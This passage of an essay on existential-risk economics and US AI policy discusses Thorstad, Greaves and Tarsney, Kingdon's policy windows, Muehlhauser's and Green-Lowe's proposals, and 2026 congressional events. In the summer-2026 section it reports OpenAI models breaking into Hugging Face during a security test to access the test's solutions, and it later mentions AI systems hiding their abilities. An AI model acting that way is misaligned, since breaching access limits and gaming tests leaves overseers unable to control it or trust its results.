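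Thorstad also tries versions in which life improves, so later centuries are worth more than this one. The table shows the value of the same 10% cut as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Value of future centuries | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in a straight line | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

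The value can become enormous, but only for someone who thinks the risk is low.

The main way to justify a higher value for cutting the risk is to suppose that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries, and the same 10% cut gains 20 of them, instead of the 0.1 it gains if the risk stays constant. Ord and Sagan both held versions of this view. Thorstad thinks there is little support for it. Whether it is right depends largely on whether dangers like AI are problems that people can solve once, or whether each new technology will bring another.

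Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom had calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise last a billion years. Thorstad replies that humanity will not last that long unless later generations also keep the risk extremely low. The risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years.

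He also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. The model left out other threats, such as nuclear war, that might kill the same people. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

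These corrections are a serious problem for philanthropists who say that reducing existential risk does thousands of times more good than buying bed nets. They are less of a problem for governments, which often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life. They hardly affect Shulman and Thornley's argument, which would reach the same conclusion even if future generations counted for nothing. Thorstad himself accepts that reducing the risk may still be valuable.

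### Whether good opportunities are few or many

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) argues that the usual case for protecting the far future, if correct, supports the fairly modest conclusion that funders, some policymakers and people choosing careers should put much more effort into reducing dangers from technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. That case doesn't show that there are many other good ways to improve the far future, or that the world should spend a large part of its income on them.

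How much to spend depends on how quickly the best opportunities run out. Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model in which the value of the next dollar halves whenever total spending doubles. They assume the world now spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, and compare an extra dollar spent this way with a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. If the extra dollar does 10 times as much good, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of the world's income, or $250 billion a year. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%. They think informed people could reasonably believe either figure, so the model can't determine whether a good programme would be a small item in national budgets or most of the world economy. Even the lower level is 250 times what they assume the world spends now.

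Greaves and Tarsney conclude that most opportunities with a fairly strong case are ways to reduce risks from technology. These include indirect measures such as better education, better forecasting and preventing wars between great powers, all of which would do good even if the risk of extinction were tiny. Many of these indirect measures already attract a lot of money and talent, so an extra dollar may achieve little, though forecasting and health care in poor countries are exceptions. It is unclear whether some other indirect measures would raise or lower the risk. Faster economic growth, for example, might help humanity get through a dangerous period sooner, or it might bring dangerous AI before anyone is ready for it.

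One proposal they find convincing is to bring every country's health services up to the minimum that international rules already require, which more than half of countries don't meet. Countries would then detect outbreaks sooner. The estimate they rely on comes from the same paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that Thorstad criticises, so the proposal's value in preventing extinction may be far lower than they think. But clinics that can detect a new virus also treat ordinary diseases, and that benefit doesn't depend on how long humanity will last.

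## How a policy becomes ready to advocate

Turning an idea into law usually takes years of preparation, followed by a short period in which politicians are willing to act. A government that wants better clinics can start from existing international health rules, but most AI proposals start with much less. In 2021 specialists could barely agree on which goals would help, yet by late 2026 members of Congress had written several detailed bills.

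### From an idea to a law

The work falls into six steps:

1. Settle whether the policy would lower the risk or raise it.
2. Find something that officials can measure.
3. Draft the text.
4. Try the policy on a small scale.
5. Gather people who can argue for it.
6. Have it ready when a policy window opens.

DNA screening has been through most of these steps. Its direction is fairly clear, researchers can test it with mock orders, many companies already do it voluntarily, and senators have drafted a bill, but Congress has not passed it. A ban on superintelligence also has a draft and supporters, but there is no agreement on its direction and no good way to measure what it forbids.

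Drafting a law exposes problems that general discussion misses. When Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy wrote a model law, people kept asking which department would run the new regulator. The group learned that NIST, the federal standards agency, did not want to enforce anything, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would similarly create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

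### Kingdon's account of policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why governments ignore some ideas for years and then suddenly adopt them. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and concluded that three things develop largely independently of each other.

A disaster or a worrying statistic persuades people that the government should deal with something they used to tolerate. Meanwhile, specialists work on policies, and the ideas that last tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt them. Politics changes separately, through events such as an election or a shift in public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes action possible. Someone still has to connect the problem to a policy and win enough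 votes for it. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

The Nunn-Lugar Act fits his account well. The failed coup in Moscow created the problem, Carter's group had studied it, and Lugar's support changed the politics. But a window is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict, so the theory gives advocates little help with timing.

It also explains which proposals get a vote, but not which ones work. People who have spent ten years on a proposal will be tempted to present any disaster as a reason to adopt it, and legislators in a hurry will take what is available. Whether a proposal would help or harm therefore has to be settled before the window opens, because there will be little time afterwards.

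### Muehlhauser's twelve policies

*A personal take on longtermist AI governance* reported little agreement. Two years later, Muehlhauser (2023) published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk from AI on balance.

He wrote that much had changed, but explained little of his reasoning. AI had advanced quickly, many people were asking him for policy ideas, and specialists had begun to draft details for most of the 12. He also thought the American chip controls of October 2022 had shown how one country could act first and then persuade others to join. None of this answered the basic questions he had raised in 2021, such as whether slower progress is safer.

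His list partly avoids those questions. Many of the policies would help a government see what companies are building and intervene later if it has to. Muehlhauser thought being able to slow AI down in the most dangerous period was more important than slowing it down in 2023. He left out chip export controls, which he thought had advantages and disadvantages, and a public computing service for researchers, which he guessed would do harm by speeding up AI research.

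Muehlhauser cautioned in the post that further study could show any of the policies to be harmful, that many experts opposed each one, and that to his knowledge none was detailed enough to implement. He was on Anthropic's board at the time but held no shares in the company and received no pay from it.

Two of the 12 ask for research money, which agencies can sometimes provide without a new law. The table covers the other ten.

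| Policy on the 2023 list | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report AI incidents | Law in California and the EU; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
| Test frontier models, with some independent evaluation | The EU requires tests; Illinois requires compliance audits from 2028 |
| Protect frontier models from theft | Required in the EU; no federal law |
| Control exports of frontier models | Rule issued in January 2025, never enforced, repealed in November 2026 |
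| Put security features on advanced chips | Congress is considering location checks |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Export licences only |
| License the development of frontier models | No law |
| Let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law | No exemption; AI companies face antitrust suits |
| Clarify developers' liability for harm | A discussion draft in the House |
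| Make rapid shutdown possible | Bills before Congress |

Incident reporting is the only one of the ten policies that is clearly law in the United States, and only in some states. Independent evaluation is partly law. Both are among the cheapest policies on the list for companies, which probably explains their progress better than any new evidence about how well they work. Muehlhauser's post may have contributed little to that progress, since he said none of the ideas was originally his.

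### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe argued in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that the main obstacle was a shortage of people to advocate for such policies. He estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates.

He got these figures by looking through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and classifying people by job title. He counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and classified managers by what their staff did. He left out government employees, most professors, people doing technical safety research and anyone who seemed to oppose all AI governance. He also left out his own staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon.

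Some of these choices are debatable, but none of them changes the result much.

| Way of counting | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Count his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Count a tenth of researchers' time as advocacy, at half the usual effect | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| Count Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
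| Count 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

He did not publish the list of names, so outsiders can't easily check how he sorted them. The figures are also out of date, because new campaigns have started since. For example, a group called Irreplaceable will spend at least $1 million on a campaign calling for a halt to frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

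Green-Lowe argued that the ratio should be reversed, with more advocates than researchers, because research affects policy only when somebody takes it to a decision-maker. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but five surveyors and two builders will produce few houses.

The value of advocacy depends on how likely the policy is to do good. Suppose a team of advocates raises a bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and the law would do 100 units of either good or harm. If there is a 90% chance that the law is good, its expected value is 80 units and the team's work is worth 4. At 55%, the work is worth only half a unit, and below 50% it does harm in expectation. Adding advocates is therefore a good use of resources for incident reporting, but risky for a long pause by one country.

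### Eleven policies without a champion

Green-Lowe also listed 11 ideas that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out fully:

- a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits
- an antitrust waiver for safety agreements
- strict liability for harm caused by AI
- visas for AI researchers
- compulsory insurance
- public money for safety research
- an international crisis hotline
- monitoring of computing power
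- limits on autonomous weapons
- tools for holding companies to voluntary industry standards
- guaranteed access to models for outside researchers

Four of these (the antitrust waiver, liability, research money and monitoring) closely resemble items on Muehlhauser's list. Two years after his post, Green-Lowe still thought they needed much more drafting.

The missing details were often the difficult part. Green-Lowe's own group supported compulsory insurance but never settled how much cover a company should need or which harms the insurance should include. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams. Green-Lowe suspected that the figure came from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls, and wanted somebody to work out a limit with a better technical basis.

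A hotline raises questions about who would answer it, what they could do, and how they would recognise a fake call generated by AI. These questions became more pressing in September 2026, when the US government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents.

Writing a detailed proposal doesn't settle whether the policy would reduce or increase risk. Visas for AI researchers are an example. Green-Lowe thought they would widen the American lead and make companies feel they had time to be careful. Muehlhauser was unsure about skilled immigration, because researchers might advance AI faster in the United States than at home.

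Part of the Center for AI Policy's strategy was to have legislation ready for a crisis, but it ran out of money and closed before the crisis of 2026. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. A former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much the group had achieved. The employee blamed the closure partly on the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and partly on funders who set a very high standard for advocacy. Some funders worried that a clumsy group would use up politicians' attention or turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

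### The case for waiting

A law passed too early can lock in a mistake. In 2022 Muehlhauser weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but a year later he thought they were slightly more likely to do harm, because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. Large chip subsidies had become law in August 2022, and it would have been hard to take the money back over a slight change of mind.

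Acting early can also tie a cause to one political party. President Biden dealt with AI safety partly through an executive order, which his successor repealed. Some advocates think relying on Biden's administration turned a fairly neutral subject into a partisan one. Green-Lowe thought Republican opposition was weak and came mostly from dislike of regulation and of Biden. His remedy was to support only bills with sponsors from both parties.

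Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that he and several others had spent years trying to work out which goals would help, and that it was not clear they understood much more than when they began. Policymakers can answer some questions about a reporting law or an audit only by trying one. This favours small, reversible laws over both a long delay and a sweeping statute.

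### The summer of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal security test and accessed the test's solutions, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days later and cited the attack, though Lieu also mentioned concerns about Anthropic's latest models. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, but its sponsors had published a draft in June. The attack drew attention to bills that people had already been preparing.

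The larger political reaction came after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said he personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

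According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the next day one House member proposed a special session on AI, another called for a new federal regulator, and Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. A policy adviser said it was the first time most politicians had heard from an AI researcher. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now".

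Older proposals also came back. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising their 2023 AI safety bill with Senator Ted Cruz. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

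The suspicion of partisanship also returned. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. That same week, Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" on television and said he hoped to make progress on a bill with Klobuchar, so he took the subject seriously despite the doubts about Coxon.

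No bill passed before the election. The House had only a week left before its break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 16 September Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to approve, by unanimous consent, a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced AI models. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the danger instead, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

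Both senators had a point. A study committee could easily use up the time available to act, since earlier congressional working groups on AI had produced little more than outlines. But Paul was asking which systems the bill covered, and a carefully drafted threshold would have made that clear.

### What could pass despite a veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party will control committees and be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. The table uses his figures to show how many Republican votes an AI bill would need if every Democrat voted for it.

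| Stage | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 40 of 185 |

Overriding a veto by President Trump would therefore take the votes of about a quarter of the Republicans in each house. Wiblin thinks a strong bill is unlikely to get that much support at present, but he sees four ways to make progress without it.

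Congress could pass measures that already have wide support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft and strengthening chip controls. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might also attract enough votes. Congress could add smaller provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could question or reject nominees for jobs that involve AI. Committees could make company staff answer questions under oath about unreleased models and any unpublished safety tests.

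The defence bill is a modest example of the second route. The version the House passed in July would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only those involving the Defense Department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would do little about AI companies directly, but it could serve as a trial, because officials would find out which incidents people report and whether anyone uses the reports.

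The table also counts votes as if the party were united. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes on AI, and says hearings and narrow measures are more likely than a comprehensive law unless another major incident occurs. A month after the election, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether it should override state laws.

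Wiblin doubts any of these routes would be enough. He wants a slowdown while AI is around human level, and guesses that Congress would impose a slowdown against the president's wishes only after another event at least as shocking as the last ones. He advises people to draft good legislation now. He expects the next debate to be different, with many legislators new to the subject and a public that might want to see AI companies restrained for its own sake. Politicians would need a simple message, which he predicts would be "ban superintelligence".

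If he is right, the policy with the best slogan will have an advantage over policies with better evidence. Advocates of a conditional slowdown or a shutdown law would need an equally short explanation of what their bill does.

### What the shock taught

The events of 2026 changed what Congress might pass much more than they changed what anyone knows about the policies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a long pause by the United States alone would lower the risk. The Hugging Face attack should make her more worried about AI. But the attack was about as likely to happen whether or not such a pause would lower the risk, so she should still put the chance at 60%, though both success and failure now seem to matter more.

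The attack did show that the power to shut a system down is of limited use unless somebody is watching the system, and that the rules need to cover unreleased models. These lessons improve the design of shutdown and reporting laws, whose direction was already fairly clear.

Coxon's resignation provided less evidence of this kind. It showed that some people close to the technology were frightened enough to say so publicly, but he reported no test or measurement that bears on a particular law. Opinion polls have the same limitation. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A legislator could conclude from this that a slowdown would be popular, but not that it would work.

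### Measures that buy later choice

One response to this uncertainty is to prepare to regulate without deciding yet how strict to be. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers now, and avoid heavy rules until the need is clear. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

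They recommend reporting requirements, protected channels for whistleblowers, the capacity to test models before release, and ways for allied governments to share what they learn. They also want regulators to be able to update definitions without a new statute. A threshold based on computing power, for example, could become useless if companies found a way to train dangerous models with much less of it.

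A simple example shows when this approach is worthwhile. Suppose strict rules gain 100 units of value if AI turns out to be dangerous and lose 40 if it doesn't. A prepared government spends 3 units on staff and systems and waits for a sign of danger. If the sign comes, it gains only 80 of the 100 units because it starts later. An unprepared government that waits for the same sign gains only 30, because it has to learn and hire first.

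| Approach | Value if the chance of danger is 30% | Value if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 2 | 44 |
| Prepare, and the sign always comes in time | 21 | 45 |
| Prepare, and the sign comes in time half the time | 9 | 21 |
| Wait unprepared, and the sign always comes in time | 9 | 18 |

Preparation is clearly the best choice when the danger is uncertain and comes with warning. When the danger is likely and the warning unreliable, adopting strict rules now is worth about twice as much as preparation. Winter and Bullock's approach is therefore less neutral than it looks, because someone who expects AI systems to hide their abilities has good reason to reject waiting.

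They write that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth its cost. That may be true, but it supports only measures known to improve the odds. Building state capacity is more likely than most policies to improve them, though it also has dangers. A government that collects details of the most advanced models becomes a target for spies. An official who can suspend a model might use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

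These dangers are a reason to write emergency powers in calm conditions. Drafters then have time to include an expiry date, a right to a hearing and a clear definition of an emergency, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have tried to do. Legislators who start after a disaster may leave these limits out. Passing the powers in advance, instead of leaving them in draft, also saves the time needed for a vote, as South Korea found when it had to approve Covid-19 tests.

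### Whether there are decades

The list of well-supported policies could grow slowly for asteroids, because a ten-year delay adds little risk. There may be less time for AI. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that if there was to be a decisive period for AI before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He did not argue for these dates, and we are already in the 2025 to 2060 range.

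Current forecasts don't narrow the timing much. Coxon said that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, and Wiblin cites evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as that year. Winter and Bullock assume only that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years or so. Other forecasters don't expect AI to match people at most kinds of work until around the middle of the century.

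Past policies give a rough idea of how long preparation takes. American DNA screening will have taken 17 years to go from voluntary federal guidance in 2010 to a binding policy in full effect. Nunn-Lugar passed eight years after the Carnegie Corporation began its programme on avoiding nuclear war. Of the ideas on Muehlhauser's 2023 list, incident reporting became law in California in under three years, and yearly audits will have taken about five years to begin in Illinois. All these ideas are older than the starting dates used here, so the true times are longer.

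The table shows the chance that the decisive period starts before a new policy is in force, if work on the policy begins in January 2027 and the period is equally likely to start in any year in the range.

| Time needed | Example | Too late, if the period starts in 2027–2060 | Too late, if it starts in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Incident reports in California | 9% | 30% |
| 5 years | Audits in Illinois | 15% | 50% |
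| 8 years | Nunn-Lugar | 24% | 80% |
| 17 years | American DNA screening | 50% | 100% |

A late policy might still help, because the period could last for years. But anyone who takes the shorter range seriously can't count on having decades to study AI policies before choosing some. Someone who expects a mid-century date has time for several rounds of trial and correction, and would lose little by trying the cheap policies now.

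The policies that take longest to build deserve an early start. Muehlhauser noted that software updates could add some security features to chips already in use, but that features built into new chips would be harder to tamper with. Designing those chips could take years, but they would spread quickly once on sale if computing power kept growing fast. If total computing power tripled every year, chips made in the two years after a rule requiring the features took effect would provide about 89% of the total. Engineers can begin the design before governments agree on what limits, if any, the chips should help to enforce.
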